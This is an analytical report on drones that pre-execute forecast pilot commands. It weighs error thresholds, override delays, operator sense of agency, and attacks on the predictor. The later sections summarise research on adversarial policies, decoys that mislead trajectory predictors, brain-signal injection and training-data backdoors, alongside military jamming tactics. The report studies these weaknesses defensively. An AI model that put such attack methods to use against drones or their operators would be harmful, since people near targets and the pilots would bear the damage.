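A drone that acts on a forecast gains something if the forecast is right and loses something if it is wrong. Call the gain B, the loss C and the probability that the forecast is right p. Waiting for the pilot's command counts as zero. Acting early pays on average only if:

p × B − (1 − p) × C > 0, so p > C / (B + C)

If the loss equals the gain, p must exceed 0.5. If the loss is nine times the gain, p must exceed 0.9, and if it is 99 times the gain, p must exceed 0.99.

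The threshold depends on which action the software predicts. For the model whose break-off predictions are right 31% of the time, turning away early is still worthwhile if the benefit of a timely turn is more than 2.2 times the harm of a needless one, which is plausible when people are beside the vehicle. Speeding up towards the vehicle has a much higher threshold, since the gain is a fraction of a second and a mistake could kill someone.

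The rule works only if the probabilities are calibrated, so that forecasts given a probability of 0.99 turn out right 99% of the time. Suppose the software reports 0.995 but is right only 95% of the time. With C = 99B, its forecasts satisfy the rule, yet each early action loses four times B on average. To show with 95% confidence that the error rate is below 1%, engineers would need about 300 independent forecasts without a mistake. To show that it is below one in 10,000, they would need about 30,000. Forecasts from routine flights would not be enough, because the software could be well calibrated on those and badly overconfident when a pilot changes plan.

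More data can't always raise p far enough. If one in 50 pilots who steer a certain way breaks off a moment later, a predictor based only on steering cannot justify a probability above 0.98 for "continue". No later command can reduce the loss from an irreversible act such as releasing a weapon. If C is a million times B, p must exceed 0.999999, and the pilot's early movements may never justify that much confidence. Anyone who thinks no saving of time could justify a wrongful death would refuse to set a finite C, and the rule would then forbid acting early at any probability below 1.

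### Unaided pilots also make mistakes

A defender of prediction could reply that these standards are much stricter than those people meet. In *Reinforcement Learning for Shared Autonomy Drone Landings*, the best participant without help succeeded in 80% of landings, while the worst with help succeeded in 90%. In most of the unaided failures, the drone landed short of the platform. Refusing help because it sometimes fails would have left these pilots with many more failed landings.

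The reply is a good argument for software that corrects a pilot's mistakes, but a weaker one for pre-execution. A drone that correctly predicts a mistaken command only makes the mistake sooner, and when it predicts wrongly, it adds an error the pilot would not have made.

A fair comparison would use the same pilots, drone and link for every method, with enough practice on each. Some pilots would start with manual control and a fixed response to lost commands, others would start with prediction, and the two groups would switch halfway. *Shared Autonomy via Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2018) adds a useful third condition, in which the software flies alone. In its test with a real quadcopter, pilots had to land with the camera pointing at one of four objects. The test was meant to compare the pilot and software working together with each working alone.

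The test would also need people to appear beside the vehicle without warning on some approaches, often enough to give reliable results for break-offs as well as routine flight. The researchers would record the pilot's stick inputs at the pilot's end of the link, before the software or jamming could change them, and ask the pilot afterwards what they had intended. They would then count how often the drone did something the pilot did not want, and measure how far it flew before recovering and how serious the result would have been. They would report the break-offs separately, because ten bad approaches could go unnoticed in results that also included 990 smooth ones.

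## Can the operator notice a wrong prediction and correct it in time?

On a delayed link, a drone that acts on a wrong prediction will usually fly some distance before its pilot can stop it. The pilot has to see the error, recognise it and send an override, and both the picture and the override take time to cross the link. The pilot may be slow to recognise the error, because good predictions make the software's flying feel like the pilot's own. The evidence comes from simple computer tasks, laboratory robots and crashes of large military drones with conventional autopilots, so the distances below are calculated rather than measured.

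### What the operator sees

On a link with a delay of 0.25 seconds each way, a correct prediction makes the drone seem to respond immediately, because the picture of the turn arrives just as the pilot's hand moves. A link with no delay would look the same, so the pilot can't tell from the picture that software began the turn.

When the prediction is wrong, the video turns even though the pilot hasn't moved the controls, or keeps going straight after the pilot has steered. A gust of wind or a late video frame can briefly look similar.

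Successful help can also make people feel more in control. Ueda, Nakashima and Kumada (2021), in *Influence of levels of automation on the sense of agency*, had 60 people use a joystick to keep a cursor on a moving target. They did not tell participants that a computer was correcting the cursor:

error on the screen = (1 − a) × participant's own error

Participants felt more in control with 33% help from the computer than with none. Their sense of control began to decline only when the computer's share of control passed 90%. Under full automation, when the joystick did nothing, they felt less in control than they did without help.

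At 90% assistance, the screen showed only a tenth of each participant's error. This helps if the computer has the right target, but if a drone's software had the wrong one, the same formula would remove nine-tenths of the pilot's correction. Pilots may not notice the assistance even if they have been told about it. Ueda and colleagues describe earlier experiments in which a computer stopped a dot from moving away from its goal, and participants felt more in control even when they knew about the assistance.

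### How far the drone flies before an override

Suppose the software wrongly starts a turn while the drone is flying at 20 metres a second.

| Step | Time | Distance flown |
|---|---|---|
| The picture of the turn reaches the pilot | 0.25 s | 5 m |
| The pilot notices and responds | 0.7 s | 14 m |
| The override reaches the drone | 0.25 s | 5 m |
| Total | 1.2 s | 24 m |

How far off course this takes the drone depends on the manoeuvre. Turning at 30 degrees a second, it would end up 36 degrees off its original heading and about seven metres to one side of its original path. If it wrongly continued towards a vehicle, it would travel all 24 metres in the wrong direction.

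The 0.7 seconds is an assumption. In *Preemptive Action* (Kasahara, Nishida and Lopes, 2019), people who were waiting to tap a target on a screen took 0.267 seconds on average. A pilot also has to decide whether the movement is an error, which leaves about 0.4 seconds for that decision. A confusing fault can take much longer. *Pilot Errors Led to $25 Million Loss of MQ-9 Drone in Africa*, in Air & Space Forces Magazine, quotes investigators who thought it reasonable to expect the pilot to analyse the situation and respond in less than 18 seconds. Our drone would fly 360 metres in that time.

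The pilot's ordinary commands could expose the error sooner. On this link, the first command that contradicts the forecast reaches the drone after it has flown 10 metres, as in the earlier example of a pilot who reverses course. Software that acted on that single command could cancel the turn before the pilot recognised the problem, but it might also act on a command the pilot gave by mistake.

If the command link is down, the override has no effect until the link returns. An outage that lasts three seconds after the pilot responds raises the total to 4.2 seconds, or 84 metres, provided the control station keeps sending the override. If the video is down too, the pilot may never see the error.

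Large drones already carry stored plans for a lost link, and these can fail in the same way. A U.S. Air Force investigation found that an MQ-1B Predator lost its command link in January 2016 when its flight computer reset. The aircraft then followed a corrupted emergency plan, descending gradually until it hit the ground. In another accident the Air Force investigated, interference from an MQ-9A on the ground cut off data from another in flight. The airborne drone crashed two hours and 13 minutes later while following the previous crew's emergency plan, because the new crew had not managed to send its own. Neither drone was predicting its pilot's intent, but each kept following a wrong plan that its crew could not correct.

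### Confusion about what the automation is doing

In mode confusion, an operator misunderstands which automatic functions are active or what those functions are doing. The U.S. Air Force's *Abbreviated Aircraft Accident Investigation Board Report* on an MQ-9A that crashed in Nevada on 7 June 2016 describes a crew that mistook normal automation for a fault.

| Time (GMT) | Event |
|---|---|
| 22:28:19 | The crew changes a lost-link setting. This also uploads a minimum altitude of 9,000 feet, and the aircraft starts to climb from 8,500. |
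| 22:28:44 | The sensor operator remarks on the climb. The pilot suspects a malfunction and switches to a manual mode, which turns off stall protection and automatic control of speed and altitude. |
| 22:28:53 | The pilot identifies the cause and cuts power from 30% to 6%, with the nose still pointing upwards. |
| 22:29:15 | The pilot notices the falling speed and raises power to 97%. |
| 22:29:47 | The aircraft hits the ground. |

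The crew took 25 seconds to mention the climb and another nine seconds to explain it. The pilot then noticed the falling speed 31 seconds after switching to manual. Both crew members were qualified instructors, and the flight data showed no malfunction.

AVweb's *Reaper Spins While Pilot Runs Checklist* describes the pilot as confused about the autopilot mode. The official report gives the cause as the pilot putting a checklist first, missing the stall warnings and not starting the recovery procedure in time, rather than mode confusion. It lists the crew's loss of situational awareness as a contributing factor. The confusion started the sequence of events, but the pilot still had time to save the aircraft.

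A drone pilot who sees an unexpected turn might also suspect a fault and switch everything to manual. If that turned off stabilisation, the pilot would also have to keep the drone steady. Prediction adds to the confusion because the software's share of control may change from moment to moment. *Multidimensional Skill Training for Human Users via Shared Control* (Lin, Byeon and Hwang, 2026) cites earlier evidence that continuously varying help can cause mode confusion, so its drone-training software uses three fixed levels of help.

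A button that lets the user take over from autonomous control may be enough for some tasks. *Sharing but Not Caring* (2025) compared such a button with shared control on a telepresence robot, and the outcomes were similar. The result may not apply to a fast drone, but it suggests that dividing control more clearly does not have to reduce performance.

### Over-reliance and loss of skill

Heavy assistance can hide mistakes that a person would otherwise correct. Ueda and colleagues published recordings of one participant's joystick movements. With 33% or 66% assistance, the joystick followed the target about as well as it did without help. Under full automation, the cursor tracked the target perfectly but the joystick did not. The screen no longer showed the joystick's errors, so the participant may have missed them rather than tried less hard. If the automation had suddenly stopped, the cursor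 would have jumped away from the target. Similarly, a pilot whose software stopped helping mid-turn could be left with the stick in the wrong position.

Over-reliance can also appear as risk-taking, as it did among the landing pilots who called themselves "reckless" after coming to trust their assistant. Evidence on lasting loss of skill is thinner. *Exploring human-autonomous interactions* (2026) lists skill decay among the possible effects of autonomous systems, but it is an editorial, not an experiment. Lin and colleagues designed their software to estimate a pilot's skill at each part of the task and give less help as the pilot improves. They tested it only on simulated novices and experts, so they have not shown that people would keep their skills.

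Some assistance may improve unaided performance. Kasahara, Takada and colleagues (2021), in *Preserving Agency During Electrical Muscle Stimulation Training Speeds up Reaction Time*, trained people with electrical pulses that moved their muscles slightly early. They reacted 8.1 ms faster immediately after the researchers removed the stimulation. A drone flying at 20 metres a second travels 16 centimetres in that time. The test did not cover the weeks or months over which pilots might lose skills.

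### When pilot and software fight for control

*A Bayesian-Based Approach to Human Operator Intent Recognition* (Panagopoulos, Petousakis and colleagues, 2021) describes conflict for control as a cycle in which a robot and its operator keep overriding each other's commands. It typically arises when the operator cannot state a goal directly.

The software can cause an error by giving control back to the pilot as well as by resisting the pilot's commands. Suppose the two have equal shares of control, and the pilot commands a left turn of 20 degrees a second while the software commands the same turn to the right. The drone flies straight, and the pilot has to command 60 degrees a second to turn left at 20. If the software then corrects its prediction and gives the pilot full control, the drone turns at 60 degrees a second until the pilot sees the change and eases off. With the 1.2-second delay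 from the earlier example, it turns 72 degrees instead of the 24 the pilot intended.

Panagopoulos and colleagues let the operator click a goal on a map. The click gives that goal a weight of 0.95, which falls steadily to 0.35 over ten seconds so that an old instruction does not dominate indefinitely. In tests with four experienced operators and a simulated ground robot, the full method inferred goals better than two alternatives. The tests did not measure whether clicking reduced conflict. Clicking would suit a pilot choosing between two buildings, but a pilot making an urgent turn has no time to find a point on a map.

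The software can also push less firmly. *SoftNash* (2025) tested several levels of firmness in guidance that applies force to the user's hand. On a scale from 1 to 7, participants rated their sense of control at 2.05 with conventional firm guidance, 5.39 with a moderately soft setting and 6.37 with no guidance. Workload was lowest with fairly soft guidance and highest with very soft guidance or none. Accuracy began to fall at the softest settings. Moderate guidance therefore preserved most of the sense of control while still reducing workload.

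### The feeling of having caused an action

The sense of agency is the feeling of causing one's actions and their effects. Some researchers think that losing it makes operators slower to take back control when automation fails.

Berberian, Sarrazin and colleagues (2012), in *Automation Technology and Sense of Control*, used a simulated autopilot to study how automation affects people's sense of control. Thirteen people with no particular flying expertise watched an aircraft and dealt with others in its path. At the lowest level of automation, they chose a new heading, entered it and pressed a button to engage it. As the level rose, the computer took over choosing the heading, then entering it and finally engaging it. After nine trials at each level, participants rated from 0 to 3 how strongly they had caused the manoeuvre, and the ratings fell with each increase in automation.

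The participants also estimated the time between engaging the command and seeing the result. People tend to judge this interval as shorter when they feel they caused the outcome. The estimates grew longer as automation increased and correlated negatively with the ratings (−0.84 on average). Automation did not significantly affect the estimates when the real interval was 750 ms, the shortest tested. Stick flying often gives quicker feedback than that, so this measure might miss a change in a drone pilot's sense of agency.

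Ueda and colleagues found the opposite pattern until the computer's share became very large. The tasks probably explain much of the difference. Berberian and colleagues gave whole steps to the computer, whereas Ueda's participants kept moving a joystick and did not know the computer was helping. Predicting stick commands is closer to Ueda's task, so a pilot could feel strongly in control just when the software is doing most of the flying.

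Kasahara, Nishida and Lopes tested whether people still feel they performed an action when a machine moves them before they move themselves. Twelve participants wore electrodes that could make their ring finger tap a touchscreen. Each participant made 50 taps, trying to tap as soon as a target appeared, while the researchers varied the timing of the electrical pulse. After each tap, participants rated it from 1 ("I did not do it") to 7 ("I did it"). The average rating was 5.13 when the pulse made them up to 80 ms faster than their normal reaction, and 1.89 when it made them 160 ms faster.

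A second experiment, with 12 new people, compared taps they intended with taps they did not. With the pulse timed to save about 80 ms, participants who were trying to tap still felt some agency. When they relaxed and let the pulse move the finger, the average agency rating was 1.1. This is mildly encouraging for error detection, because a manoeuvre the pilot never wanted should not feel like their own. The pilot may find it harder to notice a turn that is in the right direction but too sharp.

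The pilot notices that the prediction is running ahead only if the picture changes before the hand moves, so these limits do not apply directly to the prediction horizon. If the software allows for a video delay of 250 ms but the actual delay is 90 ms, the picture will run 160 ms ahead of the pilot. The muscle-stimulation result suggests that even a correct turn might then feel as if someone else had made it, though a result for a finger may not hold for a distant aircraft.

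Designers may have to choose between performance and the feeling of control. *The Sense of Agency in Assistive Robotics Using Shared Autonomy* (2025) found that more autonomy improved people's performance with a robot but reduced their sense of agency.

### Displays, cues and confirmation

A screen could show the path the software expects the pilot to fly. If the drone sends that path over the link, it arrives no sooner than the picture of the turn, but it could still save time by showing the pilot at once that the software caused the movement. If that cut the pilot's response from 0.7 to 0.4 seconds, the total delay would fall from 1.2 to 0.9 seconds, or 18 metres of flight.

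Running a copy of the predictor at the pilot's end could save more time. The copy would receive each stick command 0.25 seconds before the drone did, and its forecast would not have to cross the link to reach the screen. The pilot could see a wrong turn coming 0.25 seconds before it began, and the override would reach the drone 0.7 seconds after the turn began, by which time the drone would have flown 14 metres. This works only if both copies make the same forecast. The forecasts could differ if the drone missed some commands or used a newer camera image.

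The display could also show how confident the software is. Vantrepotte, Chambon and Berberian (2023), in *The reliability of assistance systems modulates the sense of control*, had people judge which way a cloud of dots was moving. On some trials a computer imposed its own choice, and on half of all trials it showed its confidence. The 34 people whose results were analysed had a stronger sense of agency when the confidence was visible, and only then did their sense of agency vary with the computer's reliability. The confidence figures matched the computer's actual accuracy, which an overconfident predictor's would not.

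In *Agency modulates interactions with automation technologies*, Le Goff, Rey and colleagues tested messages describing a system's next action. According to Vantrepotte and colleagues, the messages improved operators' sense of agency, performance and acceptance of the system. A drone pilot would have much less time to read such messages.

A light or a vibration in the stick takes less attention than a path or a message, and lights shortened drone inspections in work by Backman and colleagues. The signal should mark something specific, such as the drone acting on a forecast. *Task-irrelevant object response to action enhances the sense of agency* found that an automated object felt more controllable when it responded to people's actions in ways unrelated to the task. A light that flashed with every stick movement could therefore reassure pilots without giving them more control.

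Asking for confirmation, as the robot assistant CASPER does, would take at least the same 1.2 seconds on this link. An ordinary stick command takes only 0.25 seconds to arrive, so confirmation would cancel the benefit of predicting it. Confirmation suits slower decisions. In *Intent-driven LLM ensemble planning for flexible multi-robot manipulation* (2026), operators approved each plan before robots carried it out. They reported a low workload, and the process averaged 198 seconds, compared with about 300 for planning by hand.

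### Training pilots to expect failures

Instructors could insert wrong predictions into simulator flights and measure how long pilots take to correct them. This training would add no delay in flight, and for each tenth of a second it saved, a drone flying at 20 metres a second would travel two metres less before the correction.

The failures would have to come without warning. Drivers in *The Effects of Landmark Salience on Drivers' Spatial Cognition and Takeover Performance* heard a request to take over about seven seconds in advance, but a drone that assigns high confidence to a wrong forecast would have nothing to trigger an alert. Some sessions should also include gusts and normal automatic movements, so that pilots do not learn to cancel everything that surprises them. The MQ-9A crew in Nevada, for example, needed to recognise a normal climb.

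Practice alone may not teach pilots how far to trust the software. Vantrepotte and colleagues told participants after every trial whether the choice had been right, but without the confidence display, participants' sense of agency did not change with the system's reliability. Because the experiment measured this feeling, a direct test would need to check whether pilots catch errors faster after training and whether the improvement lasts.

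### Supervising several drones

An operator who watches several drones may be looking at the wrong one when a prediction fails. Suppose the operator checks four drones in turn, for two seconds each, and a failure can start at any moment. The operator then takes 2.25 seconds on average, and at most six, to look at the right screen. With the original 1.2 seconds added, the drone flies 69 metres on average and up to 144 before the override takes effect. The operator also needs time to work out what that drone was supposed to be doing, and if two predictions fail at once, the operator has to correct them one at a time.

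An alarm could direct the operator to the right screen if the software detected a problem, but a confident wrong prediction might not trigger one. The software would also have fewer commands to compare with its predictions, because one person cannot steer four drones by hand at once.

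## Can an adversary exploit the predictions more easily than a manual interface?

Prediction can make a drone harder to stop by jamming, because the drone can act on forecasts during short gaps in the link. It also gives an adversary new ways to attack, through the forecasts, the scene they depend on and the recordings that trained the predictor. Whether a predictive drone is easier to defeat than a manually flown one depends on how it predicts and what the adversary knows.

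No published attack appears to target software that forecasts a drone pilot's stick commands or infers the pilot's goal in order to share control. The nearest experiments attacked predictors for road vehicles, interfaces that read brain or muscle signals, and programs that play the board game Go. How far their results apply to drones must be inferred.

### What the adversary may know

An adversary who knows nothing about the software can still jam the link or put out decoys, as they would against any drone.

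Someone who has watched many flights can look for habits. Suppose pilots dodge an interceptor to the left 60% of the time. Ten left dodges in a row would happen by chance only about 0.6% of the time, so anyone who saw that would have good reason to suspect that software was choosing the direction. Ukrainian crews already study patterns in jamming. In *Of fiber-optics and FPVs*, Gosselin-Malo (2025) interviews a trainer whose unit compares the routes, altitudes and radio frequencies of drones that lost control, to learn how Russian jamming is changing. An enemy could study the drones' movements in the same way, but would not see the pilot's controls, and so could not tell on any one flight whether the pilot had commanded a move or the software had predicted it.

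An adversary could learn much more from a captured drone, because they might be able to extract the predictor and test it on as many inputs as they liked. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) had this kind of access to KataGo, a Go program that plays far better than any human. They could run its neural network on any position but could not see the network's internal values. They trained opponents that won more than 97% of games against KataGo at superhuman strength, using less than 14% of the computing used to train KataGo. The opponents lost to amateurs, but they had learned to lure KataGo into serious blunders. One of them won 72% of its games even when KataGo searched ten million positions before each move.

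Such a weakness is difficult to fix. In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested three defences for Go-playing AIs. Some stopped known attacks, but none withstood opponents newly trained to beat them.

The Go results show that good average performance does not protect a system from an opponent who can practise against a copy, but a drone predictor would not necessarily be as easy to beat. KataGo's opponents made half the moves in each game, whereas an adversary does not control the pilot's stick. An adversary who captured a predictor would also need a realistic model of the pilot to practise against it.

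Wang and colleagues also assumed that their target would not change. Drones that run the same predictor share its weaknesses until it is updated, so a trick that works on one may work on all. Human pilots vary more, though those who trained together may share habits.

An adversary with a copy of the training data could build a similar predictor and use it to develop attacks. *On Adversarial Robustness of Trajectory Prediction for Autonomous Vehicles* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2022) tested how well attacks carry over between three programs that predict the paths of road vehicles. About 90% of the attacks designed for one program also increased another's error, but they typically caused only 15.5% to 64.7% as much error as on the original. A similar predictor would therefore help an adversary, though probably less than the real one would.

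### Anticipating the first movement

Suppose an interceptor is closing on our pilot's drone and must commit to one side before the drone moves. Pilots evade left 60% of the time, so an interceptor that commits to the left will choose correctly 60% of the time against a manually flown drone.

Now suppose a predictor always pre-executes the most likely move. The drone starts left every time, including the 40% of cases in which the pilot wants to go right. An interceptor that always predicts left will be correct about the first movement 100% of the time.

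Those wrong starts can put the drone several metres out of position. With a delay of 0.25 seconds each way, the drone moves left for 0.5 seconds before the command to go right arrives. If it accelerates sideways at 10 metres per second squared, it travels 2.5 metres before it stops moving left. It returns to its original line about 1.2 seconds after receiving the command. By then, a manually flown drone would be more than seven metres to the right.

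In the other 60% of cases, the early start is an advantage against an interceptor that waits to see which way the drone goes. By the time a manually flown drone would be starting its turn, the predictive one is already 1.25 metres to the left and moving sideways at five metres a second. Pre-execution is still a disadvantage against an opponent who has learned to guess which way the drone will go.

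Wang and colleagues use the term exploitability for how much better an opponent's best response does than it would against perfect play. In this example, perfect play means evading left and right equally often, which would limit the interceptor to 50%. The interceptor gains 10 percentage points over that limit by exploiting the pilots' habit, and 50 by exploiting the predictor.

#### Randomising the choice

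The software could choose its first movement at random. If it starts left with probability q, regardless of what the pilot wants, the chance that it matches the pilot's choice is:

P(match) = 0.6 × q + 0.4 × (1 − q)

The interceptor bets on whichever side the drone chooses more often.

| How the drone chooses its first movement | Interceptor guesses correctly | Movement matches the pilot's choice |
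|---|---|---|
| It waits for the pilot's command | 60% | 100% |
| Software always starts left | 100% | 60% |
| Software starts left 60% of the time | 60% | 52% |
| Software starts left 50% of the time | 50% | 50% |

Compared with always starting left, starting left or right at random with equal probability halves the interceptor's success. It adds only 10 percentage points of wrong starts, but that means half of all evasions begin in the direction the pilot did not want. Waiting for the pilot's command avoids those wrong starts but delays the move by 0.5 seconds. Randomising is worthwhile only if moving at once in a random direction is better than moving in the pilot's direction 0.5 seconds later.

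That could be true in open sky. Near the ground, the pilot may be going left because there are people or a power line on the right, and a random choice would ignore that reason. Random choices would also make it harder for the pilot to learn what the drone is likely to do.

Splitting the drone's starts evenly between left and right loses more accuracy as pilots become more consistent. If pilots went left 90% of the time, a drone that always started left would match them 90% of the time, while an even split would match them only 50% of the time. An interceptor facing a manually flown drone would also guess correctly 90% of the time, because of the pilots' own habit.

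#### Using information the interceptor lacks

A better predictor can avoid much of this problem without randomising. Suppose the software also tracks the pilot's gaze and correctly predicts 90% of left turns and 90% of right turns. How often it starts left is then:

0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.1 = 0.58

An interceptor that guesses left is right 58% of the time, slightly less often than against manual control. The drone matches the pilot 90% of the time. The drone in the first example is easy to anticipate because its software acts on the pilots' average habit, which the interceptor can learn by watching. Software that responds to what the current pilot is doing is harder to anticipate, unless the adversary can see or fake the same evidence.

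Long delays make a predictor's output closer to the average, as happened with Penco and colleagues' humanoid robot. A drone on a slow link might therefore evade the same way every time, even if its software could respond to individual pilots on a fast link.

### Staging a scene that misleads the predictor

An adversary can mislead a predictor that uses the drone's camera by placing objects in view. Suppose our pilot recognises a vehicle as a decoy and starts to turn away, but the software classifies it as real and still predicts that the pilot will continue. The adversary has caused a wrong prediction without fooling the pilot or interfering with the link. FoReCo, the robot-arm system, forecasts from past commands alone, so a decoy could affect its forecasts only by changing what the operator does.

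Self-driving cars predict where nearby vehicles will go, and experiments show that small changes in a scene can have large effects on those predictions. Zhang and colleagues shifted one car's past path by up to a metre in recordings of real traffic, keeping its speed and acceleration realistic. On average, the error in the car's predicted path rose by 167%. In 62.2% of cases, the prediction moved sideways or lengthways by more than 1.85 metres, half the width of a lane. Attacks that used only the predictor's outputs worked about as well as those that used its internal workings.

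In one example, a car that was driving straight appeared to be changing lanes. The self-driving car's planning rules would have made it brake at 12 metres per second squared, harder than its software allows in normal driving. The group reproduced the attack in a driving simulator on Baidu Apollo, a real self-driving system.

Fooling a predictor continuously was harder than fooling it once. On one set of recordings, 53.6% of attacks on a single prediction moved it by more than half a lane, but only 22% did so when the attack had to cover every prediction for three seconds. A brief misreading could be enough to start a drone on a wrong turn, but an adversary might struggle to keep the software wrong while the pilot corrected course.

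*DTP-Attack* (Li, Yan and colleagues, 2026) needed even less information from the predictor. Its method learns only whether each attempt succeeded, then looks for a smaller change that still works. It made a vehicle appear to be making a different manoeuvre in 41% to 81% of cases, with changes of less than 0.45 metres. The search can take up to 1,000 rounds, each with at least one new test of the predictor. An attacker with a copy of the predictor could run that many tests, which would not be possible just by watching a drone in flight.

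In these attacks, the adversary drives the vehicle whose path the software predicts. A drone's intent predictor predicts what the pilot intends, and the adversary does not control the pilot. *AdvDO* (2022) is closer to the drone case because one car's staged driving also caused wrong predictions for another vehicle. An adversary might similarly move a decoy to change what the software predicts the pilot will do.

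Even then, the pilot's inputs would counteract the decoy. In the earlier Bayesian example, each slight left input triples the odds of breaking off, and two inputs make them even. If a decoy triples the odds of continuing, the pilot needs a third input to reach even odds. That takes another 200 ms, in which a drone moving at 20 metres a second flies four metres. A decoy that raised the odds of continuing by more would add a longer delay, and a decisive push on the stick would shorten it.

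The adversary also has to follow the staged movement with their real manoeuvre. *Realistic Adversarial Attacks for Robustness Evaluation of Trajectory Prediction Models* (2025) criticises earlier methods for changing a vehicle's past path without considering its future one, because the altered past can force the attacker into a different manoeuvre. Its method generates paths in which a car is on course to collide with a self-driving car whose software predicts a miss. An interceptor that appeared to be flying past could similarly mislead a drone's software, which might then rate an evasion by the pilot as unlikely.

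### Faking the operator's signals

An adversary could also try to alter the operator's inputs to the predictor. In *Adversarial Interaction Attack*, Koren, Ke and colleagues (2021) tested neural networks that generate a response to a person's movements. Slight changes to the recorded positions of the person's joints could make a network respond to a handshake with a punch, or to a punch with a handshake. To attack a drone in the same way, an adversary would have to alter the pilot's stick commands, either by forging them or by breaking into the control station.

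A predictor that also reads the operator's brain or muscle signals gives the adversary another sensor to attack. In *Tiny noise, big mistakes* (2020), Zhang, Wu and colleagues studied systems that let people type by looking at letters while a headset records their brain activity. They added small patterns, prepared in advance, to recorded brain signals. In one type of system, the patterns produced the attacker's chosen character more than 90% of the time on average. In another type, they worked 70% to 100% of the time for six of eight people and less often for the other two. Random noise of similar strength had almost no effect, so a system that tolerates ordinary interference may still fail against a deliberate attack.

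That experiment changed stored data, whereas Armengol-Urpi, Kovacs and Sarma (2023), in *Brain-Hack*, used radio signals to put false brain waves into the headsets. They made a brain-controlled keyboard type any character they wanted and crashed a brain-controlled drone. This is the nearest demonstrated attack on software that reads a drone operator's intent, although the interface read current commands and did not predict future ones.

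Such attacks may require the adversary to be close to the operator. Xie (2025), in *Radio Adversarial Attacks on EMG-based Gesture Recognition Networks*, interfered with an armband that recognises hand gestures from muscle signals. Accuracy fell from 97.8% to 58.3% when the attacker was one metre away, but was above 85% at three metres. Even at one metre, the attack produced the attacker's chosen wrong gesture only 25.6% of the time. A military pilot may be kilometres from the drone and from the enemy, and a predictor that uses only stick commands has no headset or armband to attack.

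### Corrupting the training data

An adversary who can alter the training recordings can plant a backdoor, a hidden rule that makes the model give a chosen wrong answer when a particular trigger appears. In *Manipulating Trajectory Prediction with Backdoors*, Messaoud, Grosse and colleagues (2023) did this to a model that predicts the paths of road vehicles by changing as little as 5% of its training examples, or about 1,600 of 32,186. When a nearby car made the trigger manoeuvre, such as braking in a particular position, the model predicted a false path for another vehicle. The trigger car could be behind that vehicle, where it should have had little influence.

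The model's error on ordinary traffic did not rise much, so standard accuracy tests would not have revealed the backdoor. But when the trigger was just a car in a certain position, normal traffic also contained cars in that position, so the model either learned the false rule poorly or became less accurate overall.

If an enemy altered the drone recordings used to train a predictor, it might learn that pilots who see a certain marking always fly straight on. The enemy could then display the marking to make the software discount a pilot's attempt to turn. They would need access to the archive through an insider, a supplier or a break-in. Militaries that share their recordings with more companies create more places where someone could alter them. The publicly described archives from Ukraine appear to contain video without stick inputs, so this is a risk for future archives that include both.

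Engineers might not notice the altered recordings. *EEG-Based Brain-Computer Interfaces Are Vulnerable to Backdoor Attacks* (2020) demonstrates a backdoor in software that classifies brain signals and notes that users seldom look at the raw signals. Engineers are probably no more likely to study thousands of hours of raw stick movements.

An enemy could also influence the recordings without gaining access to them. If its interceptors attacked from the right for months, pilots would learn to evade left, and a predictor trained on their flights would learn to predict left turns. The enemy could then start attacking from the left. Pilots using manual controls would be surprised too, but they might adapt after a few losses, while the predictor would keep predicting left turns until engineers retrained it. This route requires the least technical skill, but it takes a lot of patience and works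 only if the military trains the predictor on those flights.

### Jamming the link so that forecasts take over

Jamming can make a manually flown FPV drone ineffective, as the Modern War Institute article explains. Forecasting can help with short gaps, as it did in FoReCo's test with a real jammer.

Whether a forecast helps the pilot or the enemy depends on what the pilot wanted. If an enemy jams the drone during its final approach to a vehicle and the pilot wanted to continue, a forecast of more approach commands helps the drone hit the vehicle despite the jamming. The forecast works against the pilot only if the pilot wanted to do something else, such as turn away from a decoy, avoid an interceptor or spare people beside the vehicle.

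The adversary cannot see the pilot's stick, so they cannot wait for the pilot to change plans and then cut the link. They would have to guess when the change was coming or cause it. For example, they could send an interceptor and jam the link as the interceptor closed in, so that the pilot's evasive commands never arrived. If the drone predicted that the pilot would fly straight on, or always predicted a dodge to the left, the adversary would know where to send the interceptor.

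Jamming the control link would also disrupt a manually flown drone, and an enemy could learn that drone's fixed response to a lost link by watching it. A forecast based on the pilot's recent movements may be harder to anticipate, since the adversary cannot see the controls. But a drone acting on that forecast may also start a manoeuvre the pilot did not want, while a drone that hovers when it loses the link will not.

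Forecasting the pilot's inputs loses its advantage when jamming lasts too long. If a jammer covers the last 200 metres around a vehicle, a drone flying at 20 metres a second would go ten seconds without commands, five times the limit that Bowman and Zhang suggested for predicting a hand movement. Target lock works better for longer gaps because it relies on a view of the target rather than a forecast of the pilot's inputs.

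The jamming in Ukraine is often too broad for a drone to avoid. The trainer in Gosselin-Malo's interview says many Russian systems can now cover almost all the frequencies in use. Some drones use fibre-optic cable instead of a radio link, and the Modern War Institute article describes pictures of treetops littered with their cable. Pilots of these drones have no jammed commands to replace and very little transmission delay to hide, so they have much less reason to use prediction. But the drone has to carry the cable, which can snag or break.

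### How manual and predictive control compare

The table compares ordinary manual control with two uses of prediction. "Forecasting" means software that fills gaps using only past stick commands, and "shared control" means software that also uses the scene and the drone's position to infer the pilot's goal. The brackets show the type of evidence.

| Attack | Manual control | Forecasting | Shared control |
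|---|---|---|---|
| Jamming | Can disable the drone outright (combat reports) | Less harm in short gaps (robot arm); errors grow in long ones (robot arm) | Software may continue towards the goal it last inferred (reasoning) |
| False commands | Drone obeys commands it accepts as genuine (drone test) | Drone obeys them, and later forecasts build on them (reasoning) | Drone obeys them, and they change the inferred goal (reasoning) |
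| False satellite navigation | Can take over navigation (drone test); a pilot with video may steer by sight (reasoning) | Little effect on the forecast itself (reasoning) | Can make the software infer the wrong goal (reasoning) |
| Visual decoys | Can fool the pilot (reasoning) | No direct effect on the forecast (reasoning) | Can fool the software even if the pilot is not fooled (road-vehicle predictors) |

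A predictive drone is therefore no easier to jam than a manual one when gaps in the signal are short, and there is no proof that it is easier to jam when they are long. There is stronger support for the claim that prediction makes a drone easier to deceive. Under shared control, an adversary can affect where the drone goes by deceiving either the pilot or the software. Forecasting from stick commands adds fewer weaknesses, because the adversary cannot easily reach the information the forecast uses.

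#### False commands and authentication

Some ordinary drones have accepted false messages. *Johns Hopkins Scientists Show How Easy It Is to Hack a Drone* (2016) reports tests that did not involve prediction. In one, researchers overloaded a drone with requests for control until it made an uncontrolled landing. In another, they forced a landing with forged messages.

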